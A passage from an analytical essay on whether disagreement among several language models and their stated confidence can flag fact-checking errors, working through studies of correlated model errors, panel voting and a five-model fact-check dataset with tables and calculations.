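Perfect calibration does not narrow this range. If both models state 0.8 for every claim in the example, they are perfectly calibrated in both columns, and the limits allow any disagreement rate from 0 to 40%. If both state exactly 0.9 and are right that often, they may disagree on 0 to 20% of the claims. The publisher usually knows the confidence of only one model, so the disagreement rate could be even higher. If the second model is right on 30% of the claims to which the first gives 0.9, the two must disagree on at least 60% of them.

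The publisher can use the upper limit to work out a minimum error rate without an answer key. The two models' error rates must add up to at least D, their disagreement rate, so models that disagree on 16% of claims are wrong on at least 8% on average. In a larger panel, at least one model must also be wrong whenever the answers differ. The five models that split on 63% of Lenz Research's fact-checks must therefore have had an average error rate of at least 12.6%, if each claim had a single right verdict. Disagreement doesn't set a maximum error rate, because models can agree on every claim and be wrong every time.

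### When disagreement equals error

In one setting, disagreement between models closely estimates their error. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and settings, differing only in things such as their random starting weights or the order of the training images. Two classifiers that each have an error rate of ε could disagree on any fraction of new images from 0 to 2ε, but the observed rate was close to ε.

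The table gives averages over 100 networks for each condition, tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| What differed between the networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

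Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so a developer could estimate a network's error rate on new images without knowing what the images show. The publisher would like to do the same with claims.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal, on average over the randomness of training, if the ensemble of possible networks is calibrated. The proof is short when there are only two answers. Imagine all the models that one training procedure might produce, and take the claims that a share q of them call true. Two models picked at random disagree on such a claim with probability

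q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Calibration here means that a share q of these claims really are true. On those, a random model is wrong with probability 1 − q, and on the others with probability q. The average error rate is

q · (1 − q) + (1 − q) · q = 2q(1 − q)

A model's error rate equals its rate of disagreement with another model at every value of q, so the two rates are also equal overall. At q = 0.8, for example, both are 0.32. They match because, within each group of claims, the truth has the same distribution as the answer of one more model from the same procedure.

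The theorem holds for any source of randomness and requires calibration only on average over the possible answers. If calibration is imperfect, the gap between expected disagreement and expected error can't exceed a certain measure of calibration error. This limit is loose. For networks trained on images in different orders, it was 0.10, while the actual gap was 0.03.

The method depends on the calibration condition, and Jiang and colleagues do not prove when it will hold. Checking it requires labelled examples, which the method was meant to avoid. They also tested networks on kinds of picture absent from the training data. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, the equality held approximately in most cases, but it failed when the networks were then trained on photos and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photos.

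A more basic problem for the publisher is that assuming calibration means assuming there are no unanimous errors, the kind it most needs to worry about. If every model from the procedure calls a claim true, q is 1, and calibration requires all such claims to be true.

A panel of models from different developers need not satisfy this condition, and its members are not random draws from one training procedure. For example, if one model is right on 90% of claims and another on 50%, their average error rate is 30%, but they must disagree on at least 40% of claims. The theorem still doesn't apply if the publisher treats the panel itself as the source of randomness and picks two models from it at random. The panel's vote shares would then have to be calibrated, so that claims with eight votes out of ten for "true" are true 80% of the time and unanimous verdicts are never wrong, but real panels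 do give unanimous wrong verdicts.

The theorem also implies that repeated samples from a single calibrated model should disagree with one another as often as they are wrong. GPT-4.1 was far from this in Ding's repeat test, where the majority answer was wrong on about half of the questions even though two samples for the same question must have disagreed less than a quarter of the time.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

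The largest measurement of c comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and of 349 open models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on the questions both got wrong.

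| Leaderboard | Matching wrong answers, average pair | Expected from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Hugging Face | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The chance level is lower on the Hugging Face questions because most of them have ten options. Almost every pair of models exceeded chance on both leaderboards. Some pairs gave nearly identical wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

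More accurate models had more similar errors. According to the HELM regression, two models from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 52% of the questions they both miss if both are one standard deviation below average in accuracy, and on 74% if both are one standard deviation above. Sharing a developer added only two percentage points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture added another eight.

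Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this trend. If the key is wrong, good models that all find the correct answer count as sharing an error. Such questions make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as it improves. Badly worded questions have the same effect. These flaws probably don't account for all of the excess over chance, since weak models show it too, but they make the slope hard to interpret.

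Shared errors also distort tests that use one model to grade another. When Kim and colleagues replaced the answer key with a model's own answers, that model underrated more accurate models and overrated less accurate ones, because it marked any wrong answer it shared with them as correct. The publisher may make the same mistake if it measures its first model's accuracy by comparing its answers with a second model's.

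### How many votes a panel is worth

If nine models tend to err on the same questions, their votes contain much less information than nine independent votes would. Kohli (2026) measured this loss in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as the right answer.

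For every two judges he calculated φ, the correlation between their records of right and wrong answers. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items. The effective number of votes is then

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ the average correlation. It is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as that of the real panel. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. As the panel grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ̄, which is about 2.6 here, so a hundred judges of this kind would hardly be better than nine. Five judges already gave 1.96.

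The correlation also leads back to the disagreement formula. If two models have the same accuracy a,

P(both wrong) = (1 − a)² + φ · a(1 − a)

In the earlier example of correlated errors, φ is 0.69, higher than Kohli found for any two judges. His average of 0.39 would give a disagreement rate of 0.24 and shared errors on 6% of claims, about midway between the two columns of that table.

Judges may fail together because some items are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli grouped the items by how much the human labellers had disagreed and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty that people notice explains only a small part of the shared errors. Some items may still be hard for all the models without dividing people. Doubtful labels don't seem to be the main cause either. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same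 label, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, still far below nine.

The result changed little with the prompt, the temperature or the task. On a set of questions about which of two replies was better, the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure on the original items to 1.94, because their errors became more alike. Panels of ten human labellers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but this comparison favours people because Kohli simulated each panel by drawing independently from all the labels an item had received. This method leaves out any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

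The number of effective votes shows how much less the agreement of nine judges is worth than if their errors were independent. It can be low even when dissent is common. At least one of the nine judges dissented on 68% of the original items.

### Forecasts and ratings

Correlations are harder to interpret when models give numbers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probabilities of 568 events with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting site. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs of models, averaging 0.77. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

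Spiro concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise", equivalent to about 1.3 forecasters instead of three. Kohli's formula gives 1.2. For comparison, he cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, though these come from an earlier study of different questions.

Much of this correlation would arise even if the models had no common weakness. Both errors in a pair contain the same outcome, so an unexpected event shifts them in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and each picks a probability at random between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

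(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two forecasters who have nothing in common can have a correlation close to the 0.77 that Spiro found among the models. Two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1, because they would always give the same probability. The models' correlation therefore can't show by itself that they share false beliefs. A better sign of shared false beliefs is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

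The same problem affects part of Kim and colleagues' work. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and subtracted a person's rating from each model's rating. Any oddity in the person's rating therefore enters the errors of all 20 models. Their simulation of hiring avoids the subtraction. Each of 20 firms ranked applicants for the same job with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm ranked at random. Some applicants presumably deserved rejection by every firm, so the 20% figure measures how rarely the models dissent, not how often they are wrong together.

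### Combining the votes

If models fail together, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model on the panel. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That is well above the 60% on HELM, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. If the 87% is the share of models that chose the most popular wrong option, the share of matching pairs would be lower.

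Majority voting is more accurate than picking one of the 15 models at random, which would give an average accuracy of only 74.6%, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. The vote is less accurate than the best model, partly because it gives equal weight to several weak ones. To do better than the vote, the publisher would have to know which model is best for its kind of claim, which requires claims with known answers.

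At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if each had guessed independently among four options, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore very weak evidence that the models collectively know the answer, which Manrique and colleagues infer from it. A publisher with 15 conflicting answers would still have to choose one.

Kohli's panel shows a similar pattern.

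| Task | Majority of nine | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better reply | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the main set, the panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the average judge on 67.5%, so the vote again beat picking a judge at random. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and their majority reached 94%. Weighting the real judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score only to 72.2%, and a standard method for estimating each judge's reliability without an answer key lowered it to 70.7%. Across all four tasks, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

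*Consensus is Not Verification* found that weighting by stated confidence is no more dependable. It tested several open models on factual, common-sense, expert-level and forecasting questions. Even plain majority voting did not consistently beat a single sampled answer, and a method that helped on one set of questions often hurt on another.

The study also tested Surprisingly Popular, a method that asks respondents to predict how others will answer and then selects the answer that is more common than predicted. It can work for people when an informed minority holds the right answer and knows that most others don't. With language models, it was no more consistent. A plausible reason is that there may be no informed minority when models share a misconception.

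Correlated errors also make it risky to turn several votes into one probability. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that methods that assume independent judges can give badly calibrated and even confidently wrong results. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of true-or-false claims. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98.8% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, it is right 94.9% of the time. A publisher who assumed independence would expect about one error in 80 agreed answers but get about one in 20.

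### Choosing models that fail separately

In these studies, using models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When he kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine was worth. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models have more similar errors.

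Manrique and colleagues likewise found that models grouped by ability rather than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their evidence is weaker because they counted all matching answers, including correct ones, and two accurate models have to agree often. The upper limit on D means Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had to agree on at least 77% of the questions, however their errors were related.

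Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a sign of separate failure in the models' ordinary writing. They collected 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared the texts with a compression program. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x and C(xy) that of the two texts joined together, their distance is

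NCD = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose each of two texts compresses to 100 bytes. If they have nothing in common, the joined text compresses to about 200 bytes and the distance is 1. If they share many patterns, it might compress to 150 bytes, which gives a distance of 0.5. Some of the distance comes from how often each character occurs, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with shuffled texts and removed that part.

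They then tested the same models on ten benchmarks. Their measure of correlated failure is the share of cases with at least one wrong answer in which both models gave the same wrong answer. In terms of the disagreement formula, this is

c(1 − a − b + p) / (1 − p)

The value is 0.07 in the example with independent errors and 0.36 in the one with correlated errors. Correcting for chance, based on how likely other models are to give each wrong answer, changes these values to 0 and 0.31.

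Among the real models, the corrected value averaged 0.167 for pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for pairs whose writing differed most. Kohli's average correlation would give 0.15 in the same example, so two quite different studies point to a similar amount of shared error. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four.

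A correlation of −0.22 is too weak to choose reliably between two particular models. Without the correction for character frequency, more distant models had slightly more correlated failures, so the result depends on a technical choice that a publisher could easily get wrong. Tieman and Markou compared existing pairs and did not test whether a panel chosen this way makes fewer shared errors. Similarity of meaning was no use on its own, since pairs whose replies had the most and the least similar meanings shared errors at almost the same rate.

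### When no model dissents

Kohli's figures for the main set of sentence pairs show how much a panel's silence is worth. The counts follow from his published percentages.

| | Majority right | Majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agree | 290 | 29 | 319 |
| At least one dissents | 430 | 251 | 681 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The majority was wrong on 28% of all items but on only 9% of those without dissent. Unanimity is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges, whose unanimous verdicts Kohli estimates would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Dissent occurred on 90% of the items the majority got wrong (recall), but the majority was wrong on only 37% of the items with dissent (precision).

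Unanimous agreement was more reliable on Colombian law. Of the 305 questions, all 15 models were right on 95 and all were wrong on five, so at most 5% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Even this figure overstates the models' failures, because one of the five questions concerned a document that the models did not have, and Manrique and colleagues describe another as ambiguous. But the models split on at least 205 questions. A large panel that includes weak models will seldom be unanimous, which makes its agreement more informative but leaves the publisher with many more disputes to settle.

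When no model dissents, the publisher can't tell where the shared answer came from. If nine models learned the same mistake from the same web pages, their agreement is little more evidence than one model's answer. A low rate of dissent also doesn't show that shared errors are rare. Two models that are each right on 92% of claims and never fail together disagree on 16% of them. The earlier models, which are right on only 80% and share errors on 9%, disagree at the same rate, so the publisher couldn't use that rate to tell the two pairs apart.

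To tell them apart, it has to check some of the claims the models agree on. If it picks 100 of these at random and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the agreed answers are wrong.

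## Stated confidence tested against dissent among five frontier models

Testing the publisher's rule directly requires each model's confidence and the other models' verdicts on the same claims. Lenz Research collected both for the August 2026 version of its preprint on fact-checks. The models were leading commercial systems and the claims came from people who wanted them checked, so the test closely resembles the publisher's own work.

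### Five models and 997 claims

Lenz runs a website that checks claims for its users. Kosta Jordanov, its chief executive, and two student co-authors took the 1,000 most recent claims that met their criteria, none submitted before May 2026. They left out private claims, near-duplicates and anything from Lenz's own staff. Lenz's software had already reworded each claim to remove emotional or ambiguous language, and every model received the same wording.

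The panel consisted of Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity) and Grok 4.5 (xAI). All five could search the web. The prompt gave the date the user submitted the claim and asked for a few sentences of reasoning, then a verdict, then a whole-number confidence rating from 1 (completely uncertain) to 10 (fully certain). The possible verdicts were True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False and False, each with a one-line definition. Three claims were excluded because they had no usable verdict from Claude, leaving 997.

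The models were unanimous on 365 claims (37%), and at least one dissented on the other 632 (63%). On 400 of those 632, the verdicts differed by only one category, such as True and Mostly True. On the remaining 232 (23% of all claims), at least two models gave verdicts two or more categories apart, which the study calls substantive disagreement. On 34 of these, one model answered True and another False.

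Dissent is this common partly because the panel has five members. The rate at which two models gave different verdicts ranged from 24% of claims (Gemini and Grok) to 51% (Gemini and Sonar), averaging a little over a third. A publisher comparing only two models would therefore see much less dissent than 63%.

Of the 4,985 answers, 76% had a stated confidence of 9 or 10 and only 3% had 6 or lower. From this, Lenz Research concludes that a model's own confidence "does little to indicate this disagreement". High confidence and frequent dissent can't establish that by themselves, because the low-confidence answers could still fall mainly on the disputed claims. Testing the conclusion requires measuring how often each model's confident answers met dissent.

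### How often confident answers met dissent

The preprint reports how often each model used each confidence score, but not the dissent rate for any single model's scores. Its counts still set limits on those rates. Gemini gave a confidence of 9 or 10 on 960 claims, and the panel was unanimous on only 365 claims in total. Even if all 365 were among the 960, the panel was not unanimous on at least 595 of the claims Gemini answered confidently.

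Every model gave 9 or 10 on 451 claims, and the panel split on 36% of these, or about 162. Each model's confident answers include all 451, so the upper limit on its total is 162 plus the number of its other confident answers, or 632 if that is lower. The table shows the results.

| Model | Answers at 9 or 10 | At least this many met dissent | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 960 | 595 (62%) | 632 (66%) |
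| GPT-5.6 Sol | 827 | 462 (56%) | 538 (65%) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 782 | 417 (53%) | 493 (63%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 721 | 356 (49%) | 432 (60%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 502 | 137 (27%) | 213 (42%) |

Claude's lower limit can be raised to about 32%, because its 502 confident claims include all 162 disputed claims on which every model was confident. Its true rate is therefore between about 32% and 42%.

If confidence carried no information about dissent, roughly 63% of each model's confident answers would meet dissent, the same rate as for all claims. Gemini's rate can't be far from that. GPT's and Sonar's may be close to it too, although the limits on their rates allow for some useful signal. The study's conclusion about single models fits Gemini well but is too broad, because Claude's rate is far lower.

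The same counts show how well a threshold of 9 would detect dissent anywhere on the panel. Claude scored 495 claims below 9. The panel was unanimous on only about 76 of the claims that any model scored below 9, so at least 419 of Claude's 495 were disputed. A publisher who used only Claude and flagged the claims it scored below 9 would have had a precision of 85% to 95% and a recall of 66% to 74%. Flagging claims at random would give a precision of 63%.

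With a single threshold, AUROC is (1 + recall − false-alarm rate) / 2. For Claude, this gives an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.84, which is respectable for a score that requires one call. Gemini scored only 37 claims below 9, so the same threshold would have caught at most 6% of the dissent. Raising Gemini's threshold to 10 would have flagged 309 claims, too few to catch half of the dissent.

A publisher usually cares about one particular second model. Gemini and Sonar disagreed on about 508 claims, and at most 37 of these could involve answers Gemini doubted. Sonar therefore contradicted about half of Gemini's confident answers. With Grok as the second model, the figure would have been between 21% and 25%. The rate of contradiction depends far more on the choice of second model than on Gemini's confidence.

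These limits come partly from rounded percentages and may be off by a point or so. Claude was also singled out as the best of five models after the results were known, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new claims. The released data include every model's confidence on every claim, so anyone can replace the limits with exact rates.

### The lowest confidence on the panel

Lenz Research published dissent rates by confidence floor, the lowest confidence any of the five models stated for a claim. Each row below includes all the claims in the rows under it.

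| Confidence floor | Claims | Any dissent | At least two categories apart | Alpha for verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 997 | 63% | 23% | 0.77 |
| 6 or more | 934 | 63% | 22% | 0.77 |
| 7 or more | 848 | 59% | 18% | 0.77 |
| 8 or more | 680 | 52% | 12% | 0.75 |
| 9 or more | 451 | 36% | 3% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 126 | 9% | 0% | 0.86 |

Dissent falls steeply as the floor rises. Alpha hardly changes until the last row, probably because claims with a high floor mostly get the verdict True, which raises chance agreement.

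The rows overlap, which makes the change look less sharp than it is. Subtracting each row from the one above it shows that the panel split on about 46% of claims with a floor of exactly 9 and about 84% of those with a floor of exactly 8. Below 8, the rate barely rises further. Wider splits keep becoming more common as the floor falls, occurring on about 4% of claims with a floor of 9, 30% at 8, 42% at 7 and 54% at 6 or less. A publisher concerned about any difference in wording has one obvious place for the threshold, while one concerned about real disputes can trade precision against recall over several steps.

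The following counts, derived from the published percentages, treat a floor below 9 as a warning.

| Confidence floor | Dissent | No dissent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 (flagged) | 470 | 76 | 546 |
| 9 or 10 (accepted) | 162 | 289 | 451 |
| Total | 632 | 365 | 997 |

The warning flags 74% of disputed claims with a precision of 86%. For claims with verdicts at least two categories apart, recall rises to about 94%, but precision falls to 40% because most flagged claims involve a narrower split or none. Of the 162 disputed claims it does not flag, about 14 have verdicts at least two categories apart.

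The floor detects disagreement well, but it saves the publisher no money. Computing it requires answers from all five models, and anyone who has those answers can check directly whether they differ.

The floor might still predict what the panel's verdicts don't show, such as whether a sixth model would dissent or whether a unanimous verdict is wrong. The 76 unanimous claims with a floor below 9 would be a natural place to look for shared errors, but Lenz's data can't test this because nobody has established which verdicts are right.

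The floor largely reflects Claude's scores. Claude scored below 9 on 495 of the 546 flagged claims (91%), and the other four models together added only 51. The floor's two-way split gives an AUROC of 0.77, within the range calculated for Claude alone. Most of what the floor detects was therefore available from one call to Claude, although the study argues that confidence across the whole panel separates disputed claims from settled ones and a single model's confidence does not.

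### The same number from different models

The five models used the confidence scale very differently. Average confidence ranged from 8.23 for Claude to 9.48 for Gemini. A common threshold of 9 would flag 50% of Claude's answers, 28% of Grok's, 22% of Sonar's, 17% of GPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Gemini used only four of the ten values, an extreme case of saturation.

How often answers with a given confidence score meet dissent also depends on the model. At most 35% of the answers Claude gave with a score of 10 met dissent, compared with at least 47% of Gemini's. Even Claude's 9s and 10s combined met dissent less often than Gemini's 10s.

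Alpha for the confidence scores was 0.44, well below the 0.77 for verdicts. The highest and lowest scores differed by at least one point on 87% of claims, and by three or more on 21%. Lenz Research rightly concludes that a user can't compare confidence between models, but a low alpha doesn't rule out a separate threshold for each model. If one model always scored claims one point below another, their scores would never match, but both would rank the claims in the same order. The published figures don't show how similarly the models ranked the claims, and alpha alone can't show whether they were less confident about the same ones.

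Some of the low scores are probably mistakes. Gemini gave a confidence of 1 on 24 claims and never used any value from 2 to 7. It rated 18 of those claims True and six False, which is strange if it was completely uncertain. In the floor table, at most 14 of the 24 claims drew any dissent and at most three had verdicts two or more categories apart, so most of these claims were fairly clear to the other models. Gemini may have reversed the scale, or used 1 to mean "yes" or 100%.

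Whatever the cause, the 24 scores make the floor look less informative than it is. Dissent was 86% on claims with a floor of 6 or less, slightly lower than at a floor of 7. Without the 24 claims, it would be at least 91%, and the share of claims with verdicts two or more categories apart would rise from 54% to at least 62%. A publisher would benefit from checking a model's very low scores before trusting a threshold, because errors of this kind send clear claims to a second model unnecessarily.

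### Middle verdicts

The models agreed far more often on True and False than on the ratings in between. When at least three models chose True, the panel was unanimous 54% of the time. The rate was 51% for False, 5% for Mostly True, 7% for Mixed and 11% for Mostly False.

Confidence follows the same pattern. The models gave a confidence score of 9 or 10 to 92% of their True verdicts and 84% of their False ones, but to only about half of their middle verdicts. Low confidence could therefore predict dissent only because it tends to accompany a middle verdict, in which case the publisher could look at the verdict and ignore the confidence score.

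In the published counts, only 17 of the 365 unanimous claims had a middle verdict, so only 85 (17 claims times five models) of the 1,764 middle verdicts were unanimous. At least one other model disagreed with the other 95%, compared with 46% of True and False verdicts. High confidence made little difference to the rate for middle verdicts. Of the 889 given with a confidence of 9 or 10, at least 804, or 90%, had another model disagree. For True and False verdicts with the same confidence, the rate was between 40% and 51%.

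A rule that flags every middle verdict can therefore be compared with one that flags every stated confidence below 9. The figures below are calculated from the published tables, and recall for middle verdicts is approximate.

| Model | Recall, confidence below 9 | Precision | Recall, middle verdict | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 66–74% | 85–95% | 55% | 95% |
| Grok 4.5 | 32–44% | at least 72% | 34% | 93% |
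| Sonar Deep Research | 22–34% | at least 65% | 87% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15–27% | at least 55% | 68% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | at most 6% | unknown | 24% | 90% |

For Sonar, GPT and Gemini, the verdict detects dissent much better than the confidence score does. Sonar's verdict alone catches more dissent than the five-model confidence floor, and with higher precision. Claude is the only model whose confidence clearly catches more dissent than its verdict does. Claude's confidence must also carry some information beyond the verdict, because it flags more disputed claims than Claude's middle verdicts could account for.

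The verdict rule's success is less impressive than it looks, since much of the dissent it catches is about labels. Sonar gave a middle verdict on about 56% of claims and Gemini on about 17%. That gap meant they had to differ on at least 39% of claims, however they assessed the facts, and they actually differed on 51%. A publisher that wants to know whether two models disagree about a fact gains little from a warning that one of them tends to answer "Mostly True" rather than "True". The published tables don't show how well the verdict rule finds splits of two or more categories, where the floor did well.

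The preprint lists the 20 claims with the widest splits, which include disputes over both definitions and facts. On "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world", Gemini answered True, Claude and Grok Mostly True, and GPT and Sonar False. The models could agree about every country's laws and still differ on whether slavery is illegal where no criminal law punishes it. On the claim that the US Senate had approved a resolution to halt hostilities against Iran, Claude and Gemini answered True, GPT and Sonar Mostly False, and Grok False. Senate records should settle that claim, so the models probably found different sources or read them differently.

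### Criticism of the May version

An earlier version of the study, which Lenz Research published in May 2026, reported dissent on 67% of 1,000 claims and verdicts at least two categories apart on 34%. The models were not asked how confident they were. They had to pick True, Mostly True, Misleading or False and give no explanation. The panel also contained Gemini 3 Pro twice, once with web search and once without.

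The version of *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks* that kostaj (2026) presented on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, drew criticism there. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that the prompt didn't define the labels. A statement can be both true and misleading, so two models might agree on all the facts and still pick different labels. He also found claims that some of the models couldn't check, including one about a drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026, a few days before the data were collected. Three of the five models couldn't search the web, and the prompt included no option to answer "I don't know".

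kostaj replied that a trial version had allowed the models to abstain, but some used the option heavily and seemed to be avoiding hard questions. The same thread gives some evidence that missing search was not the whole explanation, since the two systems with web access still disagreed on 42% of claims.

The August version fixed several of these faults. It defined the labels, replaced "Misleading" with "Mixed" and "Mostly False", let the models reason before answering and gave all of them web search. Dissent was still 63%, but the two totals can't be compared because the scale, the models and the claims all changed. The models still couldn't abstain. The study's justification is that users want an answer and that a model can express doubt through its confidence score. That justification is weak for Gemini, which almost never expressed doubt. When a model has no evidence about a claim, its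 forced guess adds to dissent, and the publisher learns of the problem only if the model also lowers its score.

A more serious gap is that neither study measured how often each model would contradict itself. A commenter raised this objection to the May study, and kostaj promised to add the measurement in the next version, but the August study again asked each model about each claim only once and lists repeated runs as future work. Some of the dissent must therefore be ordinary variation in a model's answers, which the publisher could detect by asking the same model again. If Claude's low confidence mainly marks claims on which Claude's own answer would vary between runs, it predicts dissent only because it predicts that variation.

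### Other weaknesses of the data

The study had no correct verdicts for the claims, so it can't show whether a confident dissenter was right or whether low confidence signalled errors as well as disagreements. Jordanov and his co-authors plan to have people label the claims. The labels would still be open to some dispute, since human annotators of the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC reached a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.62.

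The answers labeled "Claude" come from two models. Claude Fable 5 failed to return a usable answer on 145 claims, and such failures were common enough that the researchers had set up Claude Opus 4.8 as a substitute. According to Lenz Research, the data record the substitute's answers under Fable 5's name. About 142 of the 997 "Claude" answers, or one in seven, therefore came from Opus 4.8. The mixture matters because Claude's scores supply most of the signal in the confidence floor. But the substitute's answers can't fully account for Claude's low scores. Even if every one of them had scored below 9, Fable 5 would still have scored below 9 on at least 41% of the claims it answered itself, a larger share than any other model on the panel. It is unknown whether Fable 5's scores alone predict dissent as well as the mixture does.

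Web search created a small risk that models would copy Lenz's conclusions. The researchers blocked Lenz's website for four of the models but couldn't block it for Gemini. Lenz pages still appeared among the sources in 39 of the 5,000 runs, and in ten of those runs the page contained Lenz's verdict on the claim in question. These runs were too few to change the main figures.

The chief executive of a fact-checking company also has an interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on one chatbot. His company chose the claims, reworded them and sorted them into subjects. The headline figure of 63% includes even the mildest differences, and the 23% with wider splits is probably a fairer measure of factual dispute. However, readers can still use the data and easily check the counts, because the company released its code, the claims and all the answers.

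The sample covers one website over a few months. Users often submit several claims about the same event, so the 997 claims are not fully independent and the published confidence intervals are too narrow. The results may also depend on subject. Health claims had the most dissent (75%) and the lowest share of confident answers (70%), while history had the least dissent (54%) and the highest share of confident answers (85%). The other six subjects don't follow this pattern closely.

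### Texts that divide people

If vague claims and labels cause much of the dissent, models should split most often on texts that also divide careful human readers. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using 14 published political science studies. From each study they took 100 texts and one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is about fiscal policy. Thirteen language models and the three researchers labelled the texts under the same written instructions. The researchers didn't discuss difficult cases with one another, so they had no more guidance than the models.

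They measured the models' disagreement on each text with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

| Studies | Humans unanimous | Humans split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

Models disagreed about three times as often on texts the humans disagreed on as on texts they agreed on. Ambiguity may explain both kinds of disagreement, although the texts could also be hard for other reasons, such as requiring knowledge that some readers lack.

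Changing the instructions gives better evidence. Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and added rules for borderline cases. Alpha among the three humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on the same texts. Agreement between the humans and most of the recent models also rose, reaching between 0.54 and 0.64 for several of them. Two small older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. The humans had written the new rules and were labelling the texts for the second time, which may have inflated their improvement but can't explain why most of the recent models improved too.

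In the same study, small changes to the prompt altered most models' labels more often on texts that divided humans. An ambiguous text can therefore make a single model unstable and also make different models disagree. A model that lowers its confidence on such texts would then predict dissent without any information about how other models answer. Claude may have done this on the claims in Lenz's study, but that study has no human verdicts to check this against.

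A second model isn't much help when ambiguous wording causes the low confidence. It will answer based on one reading of the slavery claim, and a third model may answer based on another. The publisher would do better to specify in the claim whether it means criminal law or any legal prohibition, and then ask again. Low confidence on a precisely worded claim is a better reason to consult another model.

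### Dissent on questions with one right answer

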